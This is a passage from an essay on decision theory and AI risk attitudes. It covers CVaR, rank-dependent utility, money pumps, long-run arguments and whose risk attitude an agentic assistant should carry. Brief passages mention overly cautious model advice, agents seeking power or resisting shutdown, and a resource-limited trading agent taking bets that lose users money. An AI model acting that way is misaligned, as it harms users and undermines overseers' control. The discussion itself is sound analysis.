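Before the toss, the plan to take Safe falls short by $60 half the time and scores −30. The plan to take Risky falls short by $100 a quarter of the time and scores −25. After tails, Safe scores −60 and Risky scores −50. Risky scores higher both times, so no trader can sell the agent Risky before the toss and Safe after it. But the agent is now an ordinary expected utility maximiser with a concave utility function.

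The only remaining departure from expected utility is the choice of benchmark. The best benchmark differs from problem to problem, so the agent's behaviour depends on how its decisions are divided into problems. If it sets one benchmark for everything it will ever do, it maximises expected utility over its whole life. If it sets a new benchmark for each task, it still violates independence, and a trader can exploit it if the toss and the later choice count as separate tasks.

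Gustafsson examines six accounts of what sticking to a plan involves and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. If the agent still prefers Safe after tails and takes Risky anyway, it acts against everything it now cares about. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it avoids the money pump only by giving up the disputed preferences, which he counts as a success for the money-pump argument. If the plan makes it unable to take Safe, adopting the plan is an option that the original problem did not include, and a trader could charge for it.

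The agent might also care about keeping to its plans for their own sake. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it once the original reasons have lapsed. He adds that a second-order preference for steadfastness is one of the agent's ordinary preferences, so it needs no separate treatment. On the sixth account, the agent keeps to a plan unless it prefers not to, so it would abandon the plan here, because it prefers Safe after tails.

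Thoma (2019) disputes the first of these objections in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*. If an agent's goals consist only of its utilities for outcomes, as Buchak holds, then its preferences between lotteries concern the means to those goals. Acting against such a preference need not defeat any goal.

The second account, on which adopting the plan changes the preferences, seems to be the accurate one for a program with a stored benchmark. Gustafsson's objection to this account is good if the question is whether CVaR is a rational preference for an agent to keep. It matters less to a designer who uses CVaR once, to select a benchmark, and then builds an agent that maximises the matching utility function. That agent isn't exploitable within its task, even though CVaR violates independence.

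### Whether an agent may care about the spread

An agent might accept some risk of exploitation if its preferences expressed something worth caring about, and Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) argues that preferences that violate expected utility can do so. Buchak defends rank-dependent utility, in which the weight an agent gives to worse outcomes is a third attitude alongside its utilities and probabilities. She argues that decision theory tells people how to pursue their goals, and that having a goal doesn't settle how to trade a better minimum against a better average.

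A review of *Risk and Rationality* lists three ways to respond to choices like Allais's: reject expected utility theory, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the options so that the choices fit the theory. Buchak defends the first in the book. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports expected utility theory on the simple ground that a good decision rule should consider every possible outcome of an act, not just the best, worst or most likely, and weigh each in proportion to its probability.

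The second half of that argument assumes what Buchak denies. An agent that takes Risky once gets $100 or nothing, never $50, so it needs a further reason to care about the average. The first half does raise a problem for tail criteria. In the coin task, an agent that plans to take Risky and maximises CVaR at 0.5 would give up $900 after heads for one extra cent after tails, because the $900 lies outside its worst half of outcomes. The agent with r(p) = p² would refuse, since that function gives every outcome some weight. Buchak's case for a third attitude therefore supports mildly reweighting outcomes much better than it supports ignoring half of them.

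Richard Pettigrew objects that agents like Buchak's value their options inaccurately. Suppose an agent can bet on heads or tails in a fair coin toss, where a winning bet is worth 100 and a losing one 0. An expected utility maximiser values each bet at 50, while an agent with r(p) = p² values each at 25. If the coin lands heads, the maximiser's valuations are both off by 50, so the squared errors sum to 5,000. The other agent's valuations are off by 75 and 25, so the squared errors sum to 6,250. The totals are the same if the coin lands tails, so the second agent's valuations are less accurate either way.

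Buchak replies that an act's value is its ranking as a means to the agent's goals, not a forecast of its result, and that an agent that gives more weight to bad cases also has reason to care more about errors in those cases. She accepts that her theory can't treat the agent as trying to estimate values accurately in the ordinary sense. This drawback seems minor for a machine, because a distributional agent can compute a mean for prediction and a CVaR for choice from the same learned distribution.

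A second drawback is more serious in practice. Briggs points out that under Buchak's theory the value of one part of a plan depends on the rest of it, so an agent can't value each part once and reuse the result. Ordinary dynamic programming fails for CVaR for the same reason.

### The long run

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser can't have both preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach. Whatever the first 99 bets pay, he would rather skip the last one, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

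Buchak's theory allows the colleague's preferences. Thoma works through the case for an agent with r(p) = p² and utility linear in money. One bet is worth −$25 to this agent, two are worth −$12.50, and three are worth about $9. Thoma reports a value of $4,004.56 for a hundred bets, but a direct calculation gives about $4,155.

CVaR produces the same pattern with Safe and Risky. A bundle of n independent Risky bets pays 50n on average, with a standard deviation of 50√n. In a normal distribution, the mean of the worst half lies about 0.8 standard deviations below the overall mean, so

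CVaR of the bundle ≈ 50n − 40√n.

Taking Safe each time pays 40n. The bundle is better when 10n exceeds 40√n, which happens when n is above about 16. The exact calculation gives nearly the same threshold, since fifteen bets have a CVaR of $593, below the sure $600 from Safe, and sixteen have a CVaR of $643, above the sure $640.

The table shows what each criterion says the bundle is worth per bet. The agent takes the bundle if the figure is above $40.

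| Number of Risky bets | CVaR at 0.5 | Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | Exponential, a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $25 | $38 |
| 4 | $31.25 | $36.33 | $38 |
| 16 | $40.18 | $43.00 | $38 |
| 100 | $46.02 | $47.18 | $38 |

The exponential agent never switches, because other independent bets don't change what one bet is worth to it. This makes the agent consistent but very cautious. It refuses a hundred Risky bets even though together they would pay more than the sure $4,000 about 97% of the time.

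Thoma uses the colleague's case to argue against Buchak. People rarely face a hundred bets at once, but they face similar small risks all their lives, such as whether to take an unreliable train to work or try a restaurant of uneven quality. According to a common view in decision theory, an agent should try to choose as it would if it considered everything relevant. For a resolute agent with Buchak's preferences, all the later risks are relevant because they change what the present one is worth. If it plans for its whole life, it accepts almost every small bet with a positive average payoff and acts nearly like an expected utility maximiser.

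The agent can avoid this conclusion by considering each bet separately. But then its choices depend on how it happens to divide up its life, and Thoma argues that the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk. An agent that relies on foresight does no better if it knows when the series will end. A CVaR maximiser that learns each result before the next bet would refuse the last of a hundred Risky bets, and therefore the one before it, and so on back to the first. It would end up with $4,000, although at the start it would have paid up to about $600 to commit itself to taking them all. If the end is uncertain, Thoma thinks foresight may also favour accepting the bets.

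Michael Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, extends the argument to ethics. He argues that nearly everyone would prefer that every decision in a long series of moral decisions maximise expected value, and that each decision should match the series one prefers. Hayden Wilkinson replies in *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?* that such arguments do not refute theories that allow risk aversion. H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Is Risk Aversion Irrational?*, argues that the strongest version of Samuelson's argument depends on an assumption that defenders of risk aversion have reason to doubt.

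The long-run argument weakens the case for caution about everyday risks but leaves the case for caution about disasters largely intact. Risky bets average out because they are independent and similar in size. If one coin decides all sixteen bets, the bundle pays $1,600 or nothing, and its CVaR at 0.5 is zero. Many small gains also cannot average away a single loss as large as their total. CVaR at 0.05 treats a catastrophe with a lifetime probability of 1% as though its probability were 20%, however many small bets accompany it.

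### Which bets to count together

A lifetime is a natural period over which to add up a person's gains and losses, but an AI system has no equally obvious unit. One could judge risk over a single answer, a whole episode, everything one running copy does, or everything that all copies of a model do.

Under CVaR, it matters greatly whether bets are judged one at a time or together. At α = 0.5, each Risky bet is worth nothing when judged alone but $49.96 when judged as part of a million independent bets, where CVaR hardly differs from the mean. A designer who trains on the CVaR of a year's total results may therefore end up with a model that shows almost no caution about any particular answer.

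Forethought's proposal to pay AI systems faces a version of this problem. Copies of a model might care about money going to other copies as much as about their own, or not at all. If they care equally, the model as a whole is in effect the agent, and paying one copy is enough to get all of them to cooperate. If they don't care at all, developers have to pay each copy. Forethought recommends paying every copy, which works in either case.

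With an exponential utility function, the unit doesn't matter for independent bets but matters a great deal for bets that succeed or fail together. Suppose sixteen copies, with a = 0.01, can each take a sure $30 or Risky. A copy that cares only about its own money takes Risky, because it values Risky at $38. If the copies care about their total and one coin decides every bet, they take the sure money, because sixteen Risky bets are worth only $69 to them, against a sure $480. By contrast, CVaR is sensitive to the number of independent bets, but multiplying every payoff by sixteen never changes how it ranks the options.

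Copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws, so their mistakes may well be closer to perfectly correlated than to independent. In that case, having many copies gives little reason to be less cautious.

A reasonable way to choose the unit is to ask whether gains in one case can make up for losses in another. An investment fund can offset losses on one trade with gains on another, so its total is what matters. A patient who receives dangerous advice gains nothing from the good advice other patients receive, and pooling the results would hide the harm to that patient.

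### Maximising the median

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed on LessWrong that an agent choose the policy with the highest median utility instead of the highest mean. A median maximiser ignores a one-in-a-million chance of an astronomical prize, while a mean maximiser with unbounded utility might sacrifice everything else for it. Over a long series of similar bets, the two rules often agree because the median of the total utility is usually close to its mean.

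The criterion can be erratic for small bundles. Suppose an agent must take either all Risky bets or all Safe ones, and uses the lower median when there are two. It refuses one Risky bet, accepts two, refuses three, accepts four, is indifferent at five, and always accepts six or more.

A median maximiser also ignores any disaster that is less likely than not. If each of a hundred decisions carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over the whole policy is 63%, so the maximiser takes it into account. If each carries a 0.5% chance, the total is 39%, and the maximiser may disregard it.

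Armstrong argues that the case for independence is weak in single decisions. Once a median maximiser has settled on a policy, that policy almost certainly maximises some utility function, and from then on the agent's choices satisfy independence. Before then it violates the axiom, but he suggests that people who work out a utility function from their conflicting intuitions do too. This defence again relies on sticking to a plan, so it doesn't protect an agent that recalculates the median at each choice. In the coin task, such an agent would pay up to $60 to cancel the later offer of Safe.

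An agent that maximizes a quantile can be exploited in another way, because quantiles violate continuity. Suppose an agent that maximizes the median holds Risky. A one-in-a-million chance of exchanging Risky for a sure $100 raises the median from zero to $100, so the agent would pay $99 for that chance. The trader collects $99 and almost certainly delivers nothing. Gustafsson describes the general form of this trade and calls the argument almost a money pump, because the agent does get a tiny chance of the exchange for its money.

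### Redescribing the outcomes

Some defenders of expected utility accept that choices that seem to violate independence are reasonable, but say that the description of the outcomes leaves out something the agent cares about. For example, a parent with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. This seems to violate expected utility, because the expected utility of the toss is an average of the utilities of the two outcomes and cannot exceed both. But if receiving the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from receiving it by favouritism, the parent can prefer the fair outcome and still maximize expected utility.

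Regret can explain the switch in the coin task in the same way. Suppose an agent values money linearly but feels regret worth $30 if it turns down a sure $40 and gets nothing. Risky is then worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 30 = $35, so the agent takes Safe. If it has to choose before the toss, neither plan guarantees $40, and it feels no such regret. The plan to take Risky averages $525 and the plan to take Safe averages $520, so the agent plans to take Risky. It makes the same choices as the CVaR maximiser and satisfies every axiom.

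If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, expected utility theory rules out nothing. Even the professor who paid the dean $60 could be consistent, if getting contract A after three swaps counts as a different outcome from keeping it. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may prefer one to the other. This rule lets the theory rule some preferences out, but makes it depend on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

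Explaining violations of independence by a real feeling, such as regret, is at least testable. If people violate independence because they dislike regret, they should stop when they choose gambles for a charity and will never learn the results. A program that computes CVaR from stored quantiles contains no term for regret, so redescribing its outcomes to include regret would fit its choices without explaining them.

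Pettigrew (2014), in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, gives a more general redescription, which he later developed in a journal article. It treats each outcome together with the act that led to it as a new outcome, and chooses the new utilities so that their probability-weighted average equals the value Buchak's theory gives the act. With r(p) = p², the worse half of Risky has a weight of 0.75 and the better half a weight of 0.25. Dividing each weight by its probability of 0.5 gives multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, so the new utilities are 1.5 × 0 = 0 for $0 and 0.5 × 100 = 50 for $100. Their average is 25, which matches the value Buchak's theory gives Risky.

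Buchak acknowledges that Pettigrew has overcome her earlier objection that no such scheme could be consistent. But she points out that the new utilities depend on where the old ones have their zero, which should make no difference. If we add 100 to both of Risky's outcomes, the new utilities become 1.5 × 100 = 150 for losing and 0.5 × 200 = 100 for winning. The agent now seems to prefer losing, although its choices have not changed. She concludes that the redescription mixes how much the agent likes an outcome with how it weighs risk, producing a number that corresponds to neither.

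That objection is persuasive if utilities are supposed to show what an agent wants. If they only have to reproduce its choices, Pettigrew's scheme succeeds, but then we learn very little about the agent by calling it an expected utility maximiser.

### Expected utility as a standard for AI

A few writers question whether rational choice must satisfy the axioms. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post, compares independence with Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians dropped to obtain new and useful geometries. The comparison shows that a theory without the axiom can be coherent. But physicists could measure which geometry fits space, and there is no comparable measurement of how an agent ought to choose.

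In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give three main reasons against the common assumption that advanced AI systems will, or should, maximise expected utility.

- Rational agents need not have complete preferences. Someone may be unable to rank political freedom against material security, and a rule against accepting anything worse than an option one has already turned down can protect such an agent from money pumps.
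- Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable for many utility functions, so a system with limited resources may do better with something else.
- The theory predicts little by itself. Some utility function fits any behaviour, including that of a system that does nothing.

The first reason does little to defend CVaR. An agent with incomplete preferences can keep to its plan without acting against any preference, because it has none between the relevant options. The CVaR maximiser, however, strictly prefers the plan to take Risky when asked before the toss, and strictly prefers Safe after tails. Gustafsson's argument against this kind of reversal doesn't assume completeness, so it still applies even if rationality doesn't require completeness.

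Completeness matters for milder violations, in which the agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between them once each is mixed with C. Gustafsson emphasises in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that versions of independence differ in the assumptions needed to defend them. His money-pump argument against the milder violations assumes completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle. A critic who rejects completeness can therefore resist this argument, but still has to answer the one about strict reversals.

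The second reason, computational limits, supports approximation more than it supports any particular alternative to expected utility. For example, it doesn't support CVaR, which is usually harder to optimise than the mean.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer AI systems that resemble tools, with consistent preferences within each task but no single utility function across all tasks. They argue that such systems could respect values that people have not ranked. They also worry that an agent would seek power and resist shutdown under many of the utility functions it might maximise. An agent that picks a CVaR benchmark for each task and keeps it until the task ends fits their description of a tool-like system quite well.

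Violating the independence axiom doesn't by itself make an AI system safer. Within any one problem, a CVaR maximiser chooses as some expected utility maximiser would, so it will seek power if that is the best way to avoid a shortfall. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, the safety comes from the task's narrow scope. The narrow scope also limits money pumps, because a trader can exploit a change of benchmark between tasks only if the system carries money or commitments from one task to the next.

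## Arguments on whose attitude to risk an AI system should carry

Most AI systems act for someone else, so a designer has to decide whose attitude to risk the system should follow. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of two people planning dinner. Nate and Kate both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both, which would be wrong for one of them.

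In work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck and her co-authors discuss agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision. Such a system could follow its user's attitude to risk, a default for users whose attitude it doesn't know, its developer's attitude, or limits that society sets to protect other people.

### The user's own attitude

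Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, and its developer either fixes its attitude to risk or offers a menu of attitudes, as pension providers do. In an example from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. A customer can choose between these portfolios without anyone modelling their preferences.

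Whether a proxy or a tool is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose an adviser stakes a cautious client's pension on a very risky bet and wins slightly more than safe investments would have paid. If the client was cautious only as a way to get money, the client has lost nothing of value. But some people also object to the exposure itself, and the adviser has harmed such a client even though the bet paid off. People who object to the exposure need a proxy, whereas a tool with a good record may serve someone who cares only about the money.

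A proxy needs good evidence of what its user wants, and choices between hypothetical lotteries don't provide it. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that estimates from such choices vary with the stakes, the probabilities and the method, and predict real behaviour poorly. Actual behaviour is more valid evidence, and people's general descriptions of themselves are more reliable, though coarse. They therefore suggest sorting users into a few broad classes rather than trying to match each user's attitude to risk exactly. They also advise against fitting everyone to one theory, such as rank-dependent utility, because people differ and the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

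Calibrating an AI system closely to a person's attitude to risk also reduces their privacy. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a position paper on health advice, opposes giving AI providers a person's mental health, criminal and financial details.

### A default for unknown users

Buchak's rule is that an agent who doesn't know someone's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, the driver of a shared car finds the back seat belts broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without belts, but not to repair them and arrive late.

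Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule already reflects a cautious attitude, because it treats exposure to a loss as worse than missing a gain. A client whose financial planner is too careful loses a chance of higher returns and can reasonably complain. The seat-belt example doesn't answer this objection, because an expected utility maximiser would also repair the belts. Injury is so much worse than a delay that nearly every attitude to risk favours the repair.

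In medicine, it may be unclear which default is the cautious one. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* argues that overly cautious health answers from language models are themselves dangerous.

Current models differ in their default attitudes to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* offered nine models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and looked for the sure number of tokens at which each model stopped gambling. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, because the test used whole numbers and such a model typically took the sure 10 in a tie. Kimi K3 scored 9.6 when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a person, and Claude Opus 5 scored 9.1 and 8.0. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 scored about 9.5 in both cases. Users who say nothing about risk may therefore get different treatment depending on which product they use.

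### Developers and bystanders

Developers can exercise more or less control over a system's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements, from complete deference to the user to one fixed attitude for everyone. In between are

- deference within limits;
- a default that adjusts partway towards the user;
- an attitude typical of the user's demographic group;
- a menu of fixed attitudes;
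- fixed attitudes that vary with the stakes and the kind of task.

They recommend that developers publish each system's track record, explain who is responsible for what, and exclude reckless settings. They also think developers' attitudes to risk should count, because developers share legal and moral responsibility for the results. This responsibility gives developers a reason to be more cautious than their users would like, because a user who loses money may sue, but one who misses a gain will probably never know about it.

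Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the intended character of its Claude models, contrasts good advice with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". It asks Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. Anthropic also worries that a model trained to always recommend professional help might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user.

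According to the document, however, Claude should also avoid wider harms. The document generally favours judgement over rules, but favours clear rules where mistakes are serious enough to make predictability critical. These principles let users decide about many ordinary risks, but they don't specify how much average return an assistant should give up to make a loss less likely.

A user's attitude to risk should count for less when other people bear the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is extremely cautious about being late. A self-driving car that copied this attitude might drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit, because speeding gives the best chance of arriving on time. Since caution about one outcome can lead a system to take reckless risks with another, limits that protect bystanders have to come before the user's preference.

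An agent can also acquire an attitude to risk that nobody chose. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents that stop operating when their resources run out, while their users still bear any further losses. Suppose a trading agent has $100 left and can take an even chance of gaining $150 or losing $300. The bet loses the user $75 on average. But the agent counts only the first $100 of any loss, so it expects to gain $25 on average and takes the bet. A heavier penalty for the bad outcome doesn't help, because the agent ignores everything beyond its last $100. To correct this, its reward has to include the losses the user bears after it stops.

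### One choice and many choices

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whom an artificial agent stands in for, which she calls the moral proxy problem. It could be the individual user, the person who would otherwise have made the decision, or someone who controls many such agents at once, such as a designer or regulator. She argues that the answer affects how much risk the agent should take.

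In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can either save one person for certain at one accident or take an even chance of saving three people or nobody at another. Thoma thinks many people would save the one, and finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to fix the same choice for 100 independent emergencies, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the gambles save fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. She concludes that a designer who controls enough choices of this kind should make the agent risk-neutral in each one.

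The smaller a gamble's average advantage, the more times it must be repeated before it is likely to beat the certain option. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which is slightly better on average than saving one for certain. Over 100 emergencies, this gamble saves 102 people on average but has about a 46% chance of saving fewer than the 100 that the certain option would save. It would take roughly 27,000 independent emergencies for the gamble to have a 99% chance of saving more people overall.

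Thoma's second example is a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, staying kills 300 people on average and changing kills 200. She expects many drivers to stay, to rule out killing two people. A CVaR maximiser would stay only at levels below 0.2%. At the 5% level it changes lanes, as a risk-neutral car does, because the worst 5% of cases include every fatal one. A designer therefore can't assume that CVaR will reproduce human caution.

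Thoma sees drawbacks in either answer to the moral proxy problem. Adopting individuals' attitudes to risk respects reasonable disagreement and suits users who feel responsible for what their systems do, but it may make more deaths overall almost certain. Adopting the designer's attitude avoids that result and fits the fact that designers determine many choices at once. But it also gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and some of those decisions will go against considered human judgement. Sharing responsibility doesn't remove the problem, because the parties must first agree whether they are deciding one case or thousands.

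If agents affect one another, a designer has a further reason to consider them together. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) gives the example of finding the set of driving styles that is safest when self-driving cars interact.

The rescue case supports risk neutrality even without many repetitions. Suppose people don't know which of the four victims they would be. The cautious policy gives each person a 25% chance of rescue, and the other policy gives 37.5%. Since each person either lives or dies, anyone who wants to live prefers the higher chance, whatever their attitude to risk. People have no such common interest when the outcomes are sums of money and one option is safe for everybody.

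### An assistant with 1,000 users

Suppose an assistant invests $1,000 for each of 1,000 users. A deposit earns $30 for certain. A venture gains $200 with probability 60% and loses $150 otherwise, so it gains $60 on average. The table gives the CVaR at 0.05 for a single user and for the total.

| CVaR at 0.05 | Deposits | A separate, independent venture for each user | The same venture for everyone |
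|---|---|---|---|
| One user's gain | $30 | −$150 | −$150 |
| Total gain | $30,000 | about $48,800 | −$150,000 |

An AI system that is cautious on behalf of each user would choose the deposits, while one that is cautious about the total gain would choose the independent ventures, which have less than a one in ten million chance of earning less than the deposits overall. With the ventures, though, about 400 users will lose $150 each, and other users' gains don't compensate them. A developer that earns a percentage of the total gain might choose the ventures anyway.

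The assistant can remove most of this conflict by giving every user a thousandth of each venture. Each user then gains $60 on average, with a standard deviation of about $5.40 and a CVaR of $48.80, so the ventures are now better for each user as well as for the total. Adding up results across people justifies less caution about money only if those people share the results.

Sharing risk doesn't help if the assistant puts everyone into the same venture. An assistant that gives every customer the same advice may come close to doing this.

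One person can also pool bets over time, as Samuelson's colleague wanted to do. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that automation could make cautious people more willing to gamble by letting them place many more bets. This argument is stronger than the one based on pooling results across users, because the same person bears the losses and gets the gains.

Suppose 700 of the users in this investment example would accept a venture of their own and 300 would not, but the assistant can't tell them apart. If it chooses deposits for everyone by default, the 700 each give up $30 on average, or $21,000 in all. If it chooses ventures, about 120 of the 300 cautious users lose money on a risk they would have refused. Buchak's rule favours the deposits. The assistant should usually ask, though, since a question burdens users far less than either mistake.

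### Sorting departures from expected utility

An assistant that follows its user's attitude to risk has to decide which choices express that attitude. Suppose a user prefers Safe, a sure $40, to Risky, an even chance of $100 or $0. But the user prefers Risky if a coin is tossed first, with heads paying $1,000 and tails giving the chosen option. No fixed utility function over money fits both choices. There are at least four possible explanations, and a general self-description such as "careful with money" isn't enough to tell which is right.

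The user may have a considered concern for the worst outcomes. The best evidence would be that the user keeps both choices after seeing them side by side and hearing the arguments for and against the independence axiom, and shows the same pattern with real money and with other sums. The assistant would then have good reason to respect that concern, within the limits that protect others. Buchak would accept such a preference as rational, but Gustafsson would still call it a mistake because a trader can exploit it.

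Part of this disagreement is about the word "utility". Thoma notes that many economists use it for whatever numbers represent a person's consistent preferences, not for how much the person values each outcome. On this definition, someone who values every dollar equally can have a concave utility function and be cautious without violating expected utility theory. The choice of Safe is therefore consistent with the theory, but the reversal is not.

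Alternatively, the description of the outcomes may leave out something the user cares about, such as regret. An assistant can test this by offering to choose out of the user's sight and report only the final balance. If the user then no longer wants the reversal, regret is a likely explanation, and the assistant should count it as part of the outcome. A fixed need, such as a $40 bill due tonight, is a less likely explanation, because it would lead the user to choose Safe with or without the coin toss. Pettigrew would redescribe the outcomes even without such a feeling, but Buchak rejects this.

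Needs and thresholds explain much caution that is compatible with expected utility. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, models were cautious in scenarios where a low result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, and rewording the question hardly changed their answers. They were much less consistent when a low result only meant less of something, such as revenue.

The reversal might also come from the assistant's design, if the designer set it to maximise CVaR at 0.5 separately in each problem as a safety rule that doesn't represent anyone's preference. Evidence for this would be behaviour that stays the same across users and disappears when the designer removes the rule. The main question would then be whether the rule prevents enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks.

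For instance, a designer could require that no user's CVaR at 0.05 fall below −$50. In the investment example, the assistant could then put at most 44% of a user's money into a single venture, with the rest in the deposit. The average gain would be about $43 instead of $60. A limit of −$50 on the 0.05 quantile would have the same effect here, but in other cases it would permit a ruinous loss with a probability below 5%. A designer can therefore use a quantile to limit how often something goes wrong and CVaR to limit how bad the worst cases are on average.

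Users who would accept the venture may call such a limit paternalistic. Thoma replies that imposing a setting is paternalistic only if the decision was rightfully the user's, and whether it was is part of the moral proxy problem. Clatterbuck and colleagues defend limits on extreme behaviour, such as an assistant spending a client's savings on lottery tickets, but offer no general threshold for recklessness.

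Finally, the reversal may be an error. A tester can rewrite the version with the coin toss as four equally likely tickets, which pay $40, $40, $1,000 and $1,000 under one option and $0, $100, $1,000 and $1,000 under the other. If the user now prefers the option with the two $40 tickets, the reversal depended on the presentation, but that doesn't show which presentation reveals what the user wants. Experiments in which people revised their choices don't show this either, since some participants seem to have deferred to any rule they had accepted. Choosing an option that pays less on every ticket is much clearer evidence of a mistake.

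Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, an assistant could tell the user how likely it was and ask whether to keep making similar decisions. A user who has just lost money may answer out of disappointment, so the assistant should ask after good results too.

The assistant can make framing errors of its own. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, the point at which Claude Opus 5 stopped gambling moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure sums appeared together or in separate prompts. The format made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Such a shift is a fault regardless of whose attitude to risk the system should carry, because the user's stakes and odds are the same in both formats.
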